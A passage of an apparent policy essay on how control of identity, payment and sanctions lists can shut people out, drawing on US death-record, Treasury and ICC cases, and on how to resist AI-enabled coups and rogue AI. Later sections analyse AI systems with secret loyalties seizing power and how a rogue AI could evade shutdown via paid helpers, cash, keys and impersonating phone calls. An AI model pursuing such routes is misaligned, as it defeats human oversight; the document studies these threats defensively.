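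The fullest account of what followed comes from Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior official at the agency. Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published his sworn declaration with a longer statement that also draws on anonymous colleagues. According to these documents, Schofield's office refused to enter death dates without proof of death, and a lawyer at the agency told him doing so would be illegal. The chief information officer instead gave the job to his own staff, who expected to need at least a few days to check the list. He told them the White House kept calling and the dates had to go in that day. They finished by the following morning and flagged about 40 records that didn't match. Someone in his office entered 8 March as the date of death for the people on the list, and the agency's software copied the entries to the Death Master File overnight.

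These allegations come from one side, but the agency has confirmed the central fact. It told its inspector general that it had added 6,231 people to its death records at Dudek's direction (SSA OIG, 2025). The stated grounds for adding them are doubtful in at least some cases. The Washington Post, quoted in the senators' documents, found a 13-year-old on the list, and agency staff who checked some of the youngest people found no sign of crimes.

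The agency also lists living people as dead by accident, up to 9,000 times a year, so the effects of such an entry are well known. American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks* reports closed accounts, lost credit and foreclosures. People can correct the entry by visiting a Social Security office with proof that they are alive. Nearly three dozen people had succeeded by 18 April, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. That is about 0.6% of those listed.

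Visiting a Social Security office may also have been dangerous. Schofield says Homeland Security sent a second list, of 2.7 million people, in late April. He says he later heard one of its officials explain over a speakerphone that people marked as dead would either leave the country or go to a Social Security office, where immigration officers could detain them.

A colleague of Schofield's checked a random sample of 25 names from the second list and found two that needed a closer look. The other 23 appeared to be in the country lawfully, and most were citizens or permanent residents. The sample is small, but if it was random, lawful residents probably made up at least 74% of the list, or about two million people. Schofield's team refused to mark anyone on the second list as dead, and as far as he knew nobody had done so by the time he retired in October 2025. FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked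 living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026) reports a denial by Frank Bisignano, who now runs the agency, but the denial covers only his time in charge, so it doesn't apply to the first list.

Martin O'Malley, who ran the agency under President Biden, told CBS News that a government able to do this to legal immigrants without due process could do it to anyone legally in the country. Brookings' *Immigrants and the Social Security death master file* argues that the practice damages Social Security's finances, to which immigrant workers contribute. The Washington Post reported that the agency removed a senior executive who had objected.

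The agency removed everyone on the first list from the death records in early June, about eight weeks after adding them. Schofield does not know who ordered this. Later that month, the agency put a different marker on the same people's records, showing that they had no current immigration status, and banks that checked their numbers could still turn them away.

The courts had little direct effect. In March 2025, a judge had ordered the agency not to give identifiable records to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that placed small teams in many agencies. The senators' documents argue that the death entries broke that order, which the Supreme Court suspended in June. Bloomberg Government's *DHS Termination of App-Linked Parole Reversed By Judge* (2026) reports that another judge ordered the government in March 2026 to restore parole to more than 900,000 people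 who had entered through an official app. Some of the 6,231 may be among them, but that ruling was not about the death records and came almost a year after the entries.

### The US Treasury's payment systems

One bureau of the US Treasury makes 87.8% of the federal government's payments, worth $5.46 trillion a year, according to the opinion of Judge Vargas (2025) in *State of New York v. Trump*. The opinion also describes how DOGE gained access. DOGE's Treasury team never had more than two members, a team leader and a software engineer.

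The government gave two reasons for letting them in. One was to find improper and fraudulent payments, which federal auditors had criticised for years. The other was to help agencies carry out the president's orders to pause some spending, including foreign aid.

For foreign aid, the bureau and the team searched incoming payment files for four account codes and copied any matches to the State Department for review. Career staff did this by hand at first, and the engineer then helped automate it. On 7 February 2025 the process flagged four files, which the State Department cleared the same day. On 10 February it flagged another, and the State Department asked the bureau not to pay it.

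The method used to hold one file could work on a much larger scale. The bureau handles over 1.2 billion transactions a year, or about 3.3 million a day. Checking a day's payments by hand, at one a minute, would take more than 6,800 clerks eight hours, but searching them for account codes only requires someone to choose the codes.

Nineteen states sued on 7 February, worried about their bank details and losing federal money. A judge restricted access the next day. On 21 February, Judge Vargas replaced that order with one that kept DOGE's team away from systems holding personal or confidential financial information. The states had also asked her to stop the Treasury from developing ways to block payments for reasons outside its legal role. She refused because the harm they had shown was the exposure of their data, so her order did not limit the power to hold payments.

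Vargas loosened her order over time. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump* records that in April she admitted one new DOGE member who had been trained and vetted, and in May she let others in on similar terms. The revised order was still in force in late November 2025, while the government appealed. States can afford to sue, but a small aid contractor waiting for one blocked payment would find it much harder.

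Some of the early alarm was unjustified. The states first alleged, largely from press reports, that DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system, but the government produced evidence against this. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the bureau had accidentally given the engineer the power to change or delete data in one system, but found no sign that he had used it. Treasury OIG's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), a June report by the department's own inspector general, reached the conclusion in its title but also listed weaknesses.

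### Judges of the International Criminal Court

The third case shows that one country's sanctions list can reach officials of an international court. The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on its staff, and by the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eight of its judges and three prosecutors. The US government said the court had acted illegitimately against the United States and Israel, neither of which is a member. The judges had ruled in cases about American forces in Afghanistan or Israeli leaders. The court and many European governments called the sanctions an attack on judicial independence.

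The US Treasury keeps a list of people under sanctions. American companies must stop serving anyone on it, and many foreign banks do the same because they need American banks to handle dollars. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde in November 2025 that he had lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards.

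It is less clear what happened to the chief prosecutor's email. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that he had lost his Microsoft account, but Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

The judges kept their jobs and their liberty, and could still use cash and any European company willing to serve them. In July 2025 a federal judge in Maine stopped the government from enforcing the sanctions order against two American human rights advocates who wanted to work with the International Criminal Court's prosecutors, because it restricted their freedom of speech, but this ruling did not restore the judges' accounts. President Biden had lifted the previous sanctions, imposed on an earlier prosecutor in September 2020, after seven months. The sanctions on the judges were still in force at the end of 2025.

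| | Death records | Treasury payments | Court judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could give the order | The acting head of one agency | The president, through the Treasury and State departments | The president and the secretary of state |
| Who had to carry it out | A checking team and at least one person to enter the dates | A two-person team and some career staff | Officials who kept the list, then every company that checked it |
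| How fast it worked | About two days | Within a day | Within hours at some companies |
| What people could still do | Prove in person that they were alive | Sue, if they could afford to | Use cash and willing companies |
| How it was undone | The agency reversed it after eight weeks, then added another marker | A court limited access to data, not the power to hold payments | Only a new president had lifted such sanctions |

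The companies in the third case knew what they were doing, unlike a bank that believes a customer has died. They obeyed because they faced penalties under American law. A central record can therefore work because others are misinformed or because they fear punishment, and the people who run it don't have to persuade anyone in either case.

### Exclusion before computers

Governments have excluded people on a huge scale with paper records. Under apartheid, South Africa used pass books to control where Black people could live and work, and at the peak, police arrested hundreds of thousands of people a year for pass offences. This kind of oppression does not require a central database, but a database reduces the number of people needed to carry it out. Enforcing the pass laws took a great many police officers, clerks and magistrates, year after year.

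Central records have also made some of these events easier to investigate. The time stamps on Dudek's emails show how little time he spent on the decision, and Treasury's logs let the auditors look for changes to payment data. Investigators cannot make such checks when access is not logged. DOGE's team leader at the Treasury, for example, had no login of his own but could look over colleagues' shoulders and ask them for data. The bureau could not list what he had seen, according to the *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026).

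A mistake in a central system is quick to correct once someone in charge wants to. The Social Security Administration restored, in one operation, everyone who would otherwise have had to queue at its offices. Courts can also be quick, but their speed varies. The first Treasury order took a day, while the first ruling against Canada's account freezes took almost two years.

Some officials in the United States also refused. The refusal by Schofield's office did not protect the 6,231 people on the first list, because another office could make the same change. The refusal may have helped protect the 2.7 million people on the second list, although the evidence doesn't show why that plan stopped.

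### Replacing the people who refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. Even a dictator today needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. These people can refuse, do the job badly or tell others. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. Davidson and his co-authors think heads of state, military officials and the heads of leading AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

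"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a small group could keep for itself the AI most useful for this, such as systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or hacking.

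Their argument is about soldiers, officials and workers in general. Applying it to the administrators of authentication authorities is an inference, though a fairly natural one:

- **Identity.** An AI agent with permission to edit the death records could have entered 6,231 dates in seconds, without waiting overnight for staff to check the list and without asking a lawyer.
- **Payments.** The Treasury had automated its search within days, but State Department officials still decided which payments to hold. An AI could take over that decision as well.
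- **Computing.** If chips needed licences, software would issue them, so only the few people who controlled the list of approved chips could refuse an order. An AI could replace those few.

Some of the steps have already happened. Officials have refused orders, a superior has found other staff to carry out a refused order, and many organisations give AI agents administrative work. Nobody has yet shown that a leader could hand a whole authority to an AI that would carry out orders the human staff thought illegal. The leader would also need the existing administrators to cooperate at least once, because they hold the credentials the AI would need. A gradual handover, justified as a way to save money, might get that cooperation without anyone realising what was at stake.

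An AI might also refuse. Developers can train models to reject illegal orders, and a model has no job or pension to lose. In the earlier example, an official who could ask five human administrators had a 67% chance of finding one willing. Five copies of one model would tend to give the same answer, so asking all five would be little better than asking one, and the official's chance would be nearer 20%. But whoever controls the model's training can make every copy comply, which raises the chance to 100%. Secret loyalties would be worse, because the other officials would believe that the safeguard still worked.

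Replacing people with AI would also be risky for the leader. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who relies on AI to seize power cannot easily also use humans to control the AI. The officials who might have refused the leader's orders might also have noticed the AI disobeying. A takeover by a small group of people could therefore end with an AI in charge, even if the group never intended it.

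Davidson and his co-authors consider AI that would be better than the best human experts in several fields. Editing a list takes much less ability, so their argument, if right, may apply to authentication administrators sooner than to generals.

### The off-switch as a prize

A system for shutting down dangerous AI would give its controller power over everyone who depends on AI. Chip licences are the clearest example. Suppose a government runs the licensing authority and uses 10% of a country's licensed chips itself. If it refused to renew anyone else's one-day licences, it would have the only working licensed chips within 24 hours, without buying any more. This would give it the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors warn about.

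Such a crude move would also stop hospital scans and bank fraud checks, and everyone would know who was responsible. Slowing rivals down would attract less attention. If the authority halved everyone else's speed, its own share of the computing would rise from 10% to 18%. It could also target one competitor, or a newspaper's cloud provider, and blame a technical fault. A threat might be enough, because a company that needs a new licence every day has a reason not to annoy the people who issue them. The system's logs would not record a hint made in conversation.

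A small group would most likely gain this power through rules that look reasonable. A government could exempt its own military and intelligence chips, arguing that the country must be able to defend itself during an AI emergency. After a shutdown, only those with exempt chips would still have AI. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, shutdown orders would come from the Department of Homeland Security, which sent Social Security the list of 6,231 people. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that an official looking for a pretext to order a shutdown could probably find one.

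A government can already shut down a data centre without an off-switch by sending police or having the electricity cut, but this takes many more people. Closing 20 data centres would take 20 teams, any of which might ask to see a court order, whereas a licensing authority could stop the chips in all 20 by editing one list. It could also stop chips in countries where its government has no police, much as the US Treasury's sanctions list affected a judge's hotel booking in France. If foreign buyers chose chips without the switch, its controller would have less power, but a rogue AI would have more chips to run on.

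Requiring more people to approve a shutdown would make the switch harder to seize, but it would also slow the response to a rogue AI. The delay matters more when people notice the danger quickly. In OpenAI's incident in July 2026, detection took 11 days, so three extra hours to collect approvals would have lengthened the agents' access by about 1%. The employee's agent in the earlier example kept its access for up to 3.75 hours, and the same delay would raise that to 6.75 hours.

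## Cash, keys, paper and manual operation

Manual substitutes such as cash, metal keys and paper records let people act without the central authentication system. People who can buy food, open a door or treat a patient this way are harder to shut out, whoever controls the system. In *A Rubicon*, the computer security specialist Dan Geer argues that countries should protect such substitutes for national security while they still have them.

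Geer starts from the premise that a society is at risk from the failure of anything it depends on, even indirectly. A pharmacy might stop operating when a cloud company its staff have never heard of fails, because the pharmacy's wholesaler uses that company. Software hides these links, so people underestimate them. As engineers fix the faults they know about, failures become rarer. People take this as a sign of safety and depend on the system even more, so the next failure does more harm.

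Spare copies of a system protect against random breakdowns, but an intruder who can disable one copy can probably disable the others in the same way. Geer therefore wants a second method that works differently from the first. He argues that software systems tend to share weaknesses that older manual methods mostly lack. For example, a virus that stops card terminals has no effect on banknotes.

He also argues on economic grounds that owners have already paid for the existing manual equipment, but no country could afford to rebuild all of it once it was gone. He wants people to keep using the equipment so that it stays tested, as a theatre's exits should be.

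Geer may be too confident that manual methods fail separately. Shops that take cash may all rely on the same cash machines, which need electricity and a network. Paper records need staff who know how to use them, and a generation of staff may never have learned. Anyone counting on a substitute should first estimate how much it could do.

### A capacity test

A simple test uses three numbers: the share of normal output that people can produce by hand, how long stocks last, and how many people still know the manual method. Suppose a pharmacy loses its computers but keeps its electricity. The figures in this example are assumed.

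Two pharmacists each work ten hours a day, spend four minutes on a prescription and together fill 300 a day. By hand, a prescription takes six minutes because they have to check the patient's other medicines in paper files and write out the label. They could then fill 200 a day, or 67% of normal. If only one of them knows how to work without a computer, the pharmacy can fill 100, or 33%.

That is enough at first. If a quarter of the 300 prescriptions are urgent, the one pharmacist can fill all 75 and 25 others, and ask the other 200 people to come back later. But suppose half of those 200 run out of medicine after a week. On the eighth day, the pharmacy has 75 new urgent prescriptions and 100 postponed ones that have become urgent, and can fill only 100 of the 175. If both pharmacists knew the manual method, they would postpone 100 prescriptions a day instead of 200, so they would have 125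 urgent ones on the eighth day and could fill them all.

Stocks may run out sooner. If the pharmacy has four days' supply of insulin and the wholesaler accepts only electronic orders, the insulin will run out after four days, however many pharmacists the pharmacy has. So the first improvement would be a way to order by phone or on paper, and the second would be training the other pharmacist.

### Cash in the Iberian blackout

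On 28 April 2025 the power failed across almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, affecting more than 50 million people. In some areas it took about 22 hours to return. Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025) report in *Keep calm and carry cash* that card spending in shops fell by 41–42% in the affected areas and online spending in Spain by about 54%. Total consumer spending in Spain fell by an estimated 34% that day.

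These figures understate how badly digital payments failed, because the totals include the normal morning before the blackout began shortly after noon. They also don't show how much people bought with cash. Cash withdrawals in the blackout area collapsed because many cash machines had no power, so people had to use notes they already had. In an earlier survey, 39% of Spaniards said they kept a cash reserve at home. Once the machines worked again, withdrawals were about 40% higher than Faella and Zamora-Pérez's model predicted. People also rushed to withdraw cash in the Canary and Balearic Islands, which never lost power.

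Dutch, Austrian and Finnish authorities suggest keeping roughly €70 to €100 in cash per household member, or enough for about 72 hours. Spain's central bank advised households to keep a reserve just before the first anniversary of the blackout, according to GPA's *[Spain] Banco de España advises households to keep a cash reserve* (2026). The Portugal Post (2026) reports similar advice from Portugal's central bank, which recommends a mix of denominations. A mix helps because a shop with an empty till can't change many €50 notes.

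The advice matters most for people who have no cash. Suppose a town has 20,000 residents who each spend €10 a day on food, and that 39% of them have €70 at home while the rest have nothing. The total, €546,000, would cover 2.7 days of food for the whole town. But 7,800 people could buy food for a week, and the other 12,200 could buy none unless someone lent them money or a shop gave them credit.

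When a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months in 1970, people kept trading on credit by writing cheques that nobody could clear. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted the cheques from customers they knew, but a supermarket cashier today would know far fewer customers.

Cash might work better in a hostile lockout than in a blackout, because the lights and tills would still be on. But a person whose bank had frozen her account would have only the notes she had already withdrawn. In an interview in *A cashless future* (Isler, 2026), the economist Aleksander Berentsen calls cash essential under authoritarian or corrupt governments because they can seize anything in a bank account. Governments can also invalidate cash, as India did in November 2016 when it gave about four hours' notice that its two highest-denomination banknotes, 86% of the currency by value, would no longer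 be legal tender. Unlike an account freeze, that affected everyone, including the government's supporters.

### Maersk's surviving copy

In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to the Danish shipping company Maersk. It did most of its damage within seven minutes, according to *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, a Dark Reading report on a talk by Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief the following year. The software ruined 49,000 laptops and wiped out the records used to control who could log in, along with their online backups. Geer worries about this weakness of identical copies.

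One copy of Maersk's login records survived because a power cut had disconnected the office that held it. Powell said the office was in Lagos, though another well-known account places it in Ghana. Maersk flew the copy to Copenhagen and took nine days to restore the login system. Powell thinks a company should aim for 24 hours, since it can repair little else until people can log in.

Ships kept arriving while Maersk's computers were down. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that volumes fell by only 20% during ten days without computers, so staff had handled 80% by hand (iTnews, *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). That figure probably overstates how much was done by hand. Fortune (2017) reported that ports had been unable to accept new arrivals and that customers had no idea where their cargo was. It also reported that Maersk was taking online bookings again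 by the Friday, three days after the attack, so computers must have handled some of the 80%.

Employees also improvised with digital tools, organising much of the recovery through WhatsApp on their own phones. This worked because NotPetya had not affected WhatsApp, but WhatsApp is also a central service, and it went down with Facebook in 2021. Snabe warned that people would no longer be able to compensate for an attack like this once every document was digital and ships steered themselves.

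An offline copy of the login records would also help people recover from a hostile authority, if it was made before the takeover. It would restore the accounts of engineers whom an AI had locked out, but also any accounts the AI had already obtained when the copy was made, so someone would have to check the records before using them.

### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals provide the best measurements of manual work, because criminals repeatedly lock their computers for ransom. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) examines these attacks using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. An earlier version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The study compared these hospitals with others in the same state, excluding close neighbours.

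According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. On the first part of the capacity test, hospitals did about as well as Maersk. But in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% among patients who had already been admitted when an attack began.

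The size of that increase is uncertain. In the earlier version, the main comparison showed a rise of 21%, or about eight extra deaths per 1,000 patients, and a difference that large had a 7% probability of arising by chance. A second comparison, with hospitals that were attacked later, showed a rise of 36%. Neither showed a similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. But many attacks caused little disruption, which lowers the average. In the 31 most disruptive attacks, deaths in hospital rose by 36–55%.

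The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a milder effect on British hospitals. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen et al., 2019) found that admissions fell by about 6% at infected hospitals and that total activity across the health service did not change significantly.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies that help to explain why switching to paper can keep a hospital open but still lead to deaths. A paper chart can replace a computer's record, but it doesn't warn anyone about a dangerous dose. During the attacks, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. If staff missed an allergy at admission, the ward was unlikely to discover it later. Some nurses gave patients bells and whistles because the call buttons had failed.

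Attacked hospitals could also send patients elsewhere. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, with no rise in their own death rates. But a study in Straw and colleagues' review found that, at hospitals near an attacked one, the share of patients who survived a cardiac arrest outside hospital with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The second figure could reflect one survivor among 22 patients, so the change may rest on very few people. If a hostile authority refused to authenticate any hospital in a region, patients would have no working hospital nearby.

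### Metal keys and manual switches

Straw and colleagues also collected Reddit posts, including some by hospital staff who said that broken door and paging systems had prevented life-saving care. Nobody has verified these accounts, but a metal key at each ward would be a cheap precaution.

A metal key can't be revoked, which makes it useful but also dangerous. At the employee's company, about 1,500 people leave each year. If everyone had a key and 1% of leavers kept theirs, former employees would have 15 more keys each year, and the company could cancel them only by changing the locks. It would be better to keep a few keys in a sealed box with a guard who knows the engineers by sight. The guard would have to be willing to open the box for someone whose badge had stopped working.

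Ukraine's power companies have shown how useful manual switches can be against a hostile operator. In December 2015 intruders took over their control systems, cut off about 225,000 customers and locked the staff out. Crews drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. Geer supported a US Senate bill to explore similar protection for American power grids, and Congress passed a version in 2019 that set up a pilot programme.

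### Food rations in Jharkhand

People also need a substitute when the system is working but wrongly rejects someone. In 2016 the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring people to pass an Aadhaar fingerprint check to collect subsidised food. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested the effect by randomly choosing which of 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million recipients in total, would introduce the check first. In the other subdistricts, people could still collect food without it for the time being.

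The fingerprint check alone did not reduce the theft of grain. A likely reason is that shopkeepers were giving real customers less than their due, and a fingerprint shows who came to the shop but not how much food they took home. The check also cut the food received by households that had not already linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, by about 10% on average.

In 2017 the state went further and used the electronic records to work out how much grain each shop should have left, then reduced new deliveries by that amount. Theft fell sharply, but customers also received much less grain. Shopkeepers who had already sold the missing grain passed part of the shortage on to customers. This reform had no randomly chosen comparison group, so its effects are less certain. Altogether, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the changes.

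Jharkhand had ways around a failed fingerprint check, such as a one-time code sent to a phone, but they didn't help the people who needed them most. A family without a registered phone couldn't use the code, and shopkeepers had little reason to help because they could keep the food that a refused family didn't collect.

An earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh went much better. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, studied biometric cards for wage and pension payments across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. The cards reduced corruption without making it harder for people to get into the programmes. The state continued to pay people without cards by the old method. This override plausibly explains part of the difference in results, though the two schemes also differed in other ways.

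Someone who gains nothing from a refusal should therefore be able to grant an exception without asking the central system. A village official, for example, could sign a slip for a refused family and keep a copy for auditors. This would let some fraud through. If the fingerprint check wrongly refused 30 of a shop's 1,000 families each month, and signed slips got all 30 their rations but also let through ten false claims, the state would pay for ten extra rations to feed 30 families.

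### How substitutes help both people and a rogue AI

Manual substitutes make it easier to use a shutdown against a rogue AI, because people can endure the shutdown for longer. Suppose officials will accept a total loss equal to two days of normal output from shops, pharmacies and hospitals. If manual work maintains 20% of output, each day of shutdown loses 0.8 of a day's output, and officials must stop after 2.5 days. If it maintains 80%, they can continue for ten days. If chips need a new licence every week, an internet shutdown might have to last seven days before every licensed chip stopped, which only the society that maintains 80% of output could endure.

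The same ten days would make a hostile lockout less effective. Maersk took nine days to restore its login system, so the better-prepared society might just have time to rebuild its own. Whoever ordered the lockout would also have less power to make demands, because people could refuse and still eat. But this protection is weaker when the lockout targets a few named opponents rather than a whole population. A judge who loses her bank account can use cash, as the sanctioned judges in The Hague could, but she needs a friend or an employer willing to supply it.

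A rogue AI could use the same substitutes through people it had paid or persuaded. A helper with cash could rent a room, buy second-hand chips and pay other helpers, and no bank would see the purchases. A helper with a metal key could enter a building after the company had cancelled every badge. The AI could also use computers that people kept outside the licensing system for emergencies, and it might look for those first.

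Physical work limits what an AI can do this way. If it paid 100 helpers €100 a day in cash and each withdrawal were capped at €500, somebody would have to make 20 withdrawals a day. From July 2027, an EU law will also bar businesses from accepting more than €10,000 in cash for a purchase, far less than the price of a new server with eight advanced AI chips. A criminal seller could ignore the limit, but the AI would have to find one.

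An AI needs a helper to spend cash or turn a key, but not to make a phone call. It could call 1,000 pharmacies at once in a convincing human voice. The phone line that would keep the pharmacy supplied with insulin could therefore also carry false orders. The wholesaler could reduce this risk by calling the pharmacy back on a number from a printed list.

### Decline, upkeep and law

People in the euro area used cash for 79% of purchases in shops and similar places in 2016 and 52% in 2024, according to European Central Bank surveys. Yet Faella and Zamora-Pérez note that the value of euro banknotes in circulation has stayed above 10% of the area's economic output for ten years. People are keeping cash even as they spend it less often, and that cash is useful in a short emergency. In a long one, a town would also need shops with change in the till and somewhere to get more notes. Such places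 are disappearing. In Britain, banks and building societies have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015.

Manual skills are harder to keep in reserve than cash because they fade without practice. Geer cites reports that airline pilots who rely on automation become worse at flying by hand, and a magazine's proposal to require a minimum number of manual take-offs and landings every six months. The pharmacy could similarly work by hand on four days a year. If its two pharmacists together filled 200 prescriptions on each of those days instead of 300, they would postpone 400 of the roughly 90,000 they fill a year, or less than 0.5%, most by a day or two. Practising on a quiet day would also reveal problems such as the wholesaler that accepts only electronic orders.

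A single business may still find it hard to justify the cost of keeping manual substitutes, because much of the benefit goes to others. A shop that stops taking cash saves money every day, and in an emergency its customers can go to a competitor that still takes it, unless every shop has stopped. Countries may have a stronger incentive. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that AI accidents could become a normal part of life, and that a country able to withstand them might eventually gain more from AI than one that adopted it earlier. The argument is about resilience in general, but manual substitutes are one way to achieve it.

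Some governments have begun to protect cash by law. When Geer wrote his essay, Massachusetts was the only US state he knew of that required shops to accept it, and several others have since followed. Hungary added a right to pay in cash to its constitution in April 2025. Since January 2026, Australia has required larger petrol stations and grocery shops to accept cash for in-person purchases of up to A$500 between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. The European Commission proposed rules on access to cash in 2023, and in 2026 the European Central Bank was still urging lawmakers to complete them.

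These laws mostly concern whether a shop must accept cash. They do less to ensure that a shop can complete the sale when its systems are down. An Australian petrol station could comply fully and still be unable to sell fuel if its pumps needed permission from a remote server.

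## Dividing control so that it can stop an AI without being seized

Cash and metal keys reduce the harm a captured authority can do. Dividing control is meant to prevent the capture by requiring several people to act together to use the authority's powers. But those people must still be able to act quickly against a rogue AI. Nuclear planners have faced a similar problem since the early Cold War.

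### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and never otherwise. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders call this the always/never rule. The department allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a weapon will go off by accident in normal conditions during its lifetime. Feaver (2017) told the US Senate in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that measures which serve one aim can harm the other. For example, letting junior officers use the weapons makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but raises the risk that one of them will fire without permission.

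Coded locks shift the balance towards "never". Crews can't arm a locked weapon until they enter a code, so thieves and rebellious soldiers can't use it. But the code may not reach a loyal crew in wartime, when communications are likely to fail, as the Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* points out. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) records that the American military strongly opposed the locks, partly because it feared they would make weapons less reliable. President Kennedy ordered them anyway in 1962. The generals came to accept the locks because they could put locked weapons near the front without worrying that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

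An official lock may provide no real protection. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that until 1977 the code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code was ever used. Blair's evidence is stronger, because crews following a 1973 manual had to keep the switches at zero, and an unlock code first appears in the launch checklist in 1978. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter rules give people more reason to find workarounds that their superiors don't know about.

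The always/never problem is harder to solve for an authentication authority than for a weapon. Officials must always be able to cut off a rogue AI, but the system must never let anyone cut off other users without good reason. A weapon that fails to fire usually leaves things as they were, but people can die if a login service either refuses a doctor or admits a rogue AI.

In 1971 the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union. According to Bellovin, the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". They divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer.

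### Any three of five

Threshold control does something similar with mathematics. Suppose a signing key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each holder one point on it, at heights 10, 13 and 16 for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Any two of these points determine the line, and its height at *x* = 0 is the key. A single point doesn't help, because lines through it can have any height at *x* = 0. A threshold of three uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers, and some let each holder contribute part of a signature so that the whole key never exists in one place.

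Suppose any three of five holders can act, and each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, whether by bribery, deception or theft. An adversary needs at least three of them, which has a probability of

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

The 10 is the number of ways to choose three people from five. If each holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the same formula gives the chance that too few can be found to act:

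10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

A single holder would have a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable, so requiring three of five holders makes both risks much lower. Compared with three of five, other thresholds lower one risk but raise the other.

| Signatures needed from five holders | Chance of seizure | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
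| 1 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The last column understates the risk if an adversary wants to prevent action, because a compromised holder can refuse to sign. Each holder then has a 14.5% chance of being compromised or unavailable, and the chance that at least three of five fail to sign rises from 0.86% to 2.4%.

### When five holders amount to one

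These figures assume that the holders fail independently, but holders who share software can fail together. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit required several employees to approve each transfer, yet thieves took about $1.5 billion in February 2025. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* traces the theft to the outside platform that the employees used to approve transfers. The thieves had compromised one of the platform's developers, so they did not need to win over each employee.

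If all five holders use the same software, and it has a 2% chance of being compromised, the risk of seizure is 2% + 98% × 0.12%, or about 2.1%. That is 18 times the original 0.12%, and adding more holders who use the same software would not bring it below 2%.

People who share control can also fall for the same deception. In April 2026, intruders took over the powers of a security council at Drift, a cryptocurrency trading platform, and stole about $280 million (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*). *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, attributes the theft to North Koreans who exploited people's trust.

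An AI assistant could mislead all five holders at once. Suppose each holder asks an assistant whether a request is genuine and follows its advice, and the assistant wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests. If all five use the same assistant, a harmful request has a 5% chance of being approved, the same as if there were only one holder.

Using different assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.25, when 15 openly available models checked claims. In a simple model that treats the correlation as the share of risk common to all the assistants, the chance of a wrongful approval would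 be 3.9% at a correlation of 0.77 and 1.3% at 0.25, compared with 0.12% if their errors were independent.

Neither study tested assistants that advise key holders, so these are rough estimates. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. Phoning the person who supposedly made the request would be a more independent check than asking a second AI, provided the key holder already knew the number.

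### What happens if nobody signs

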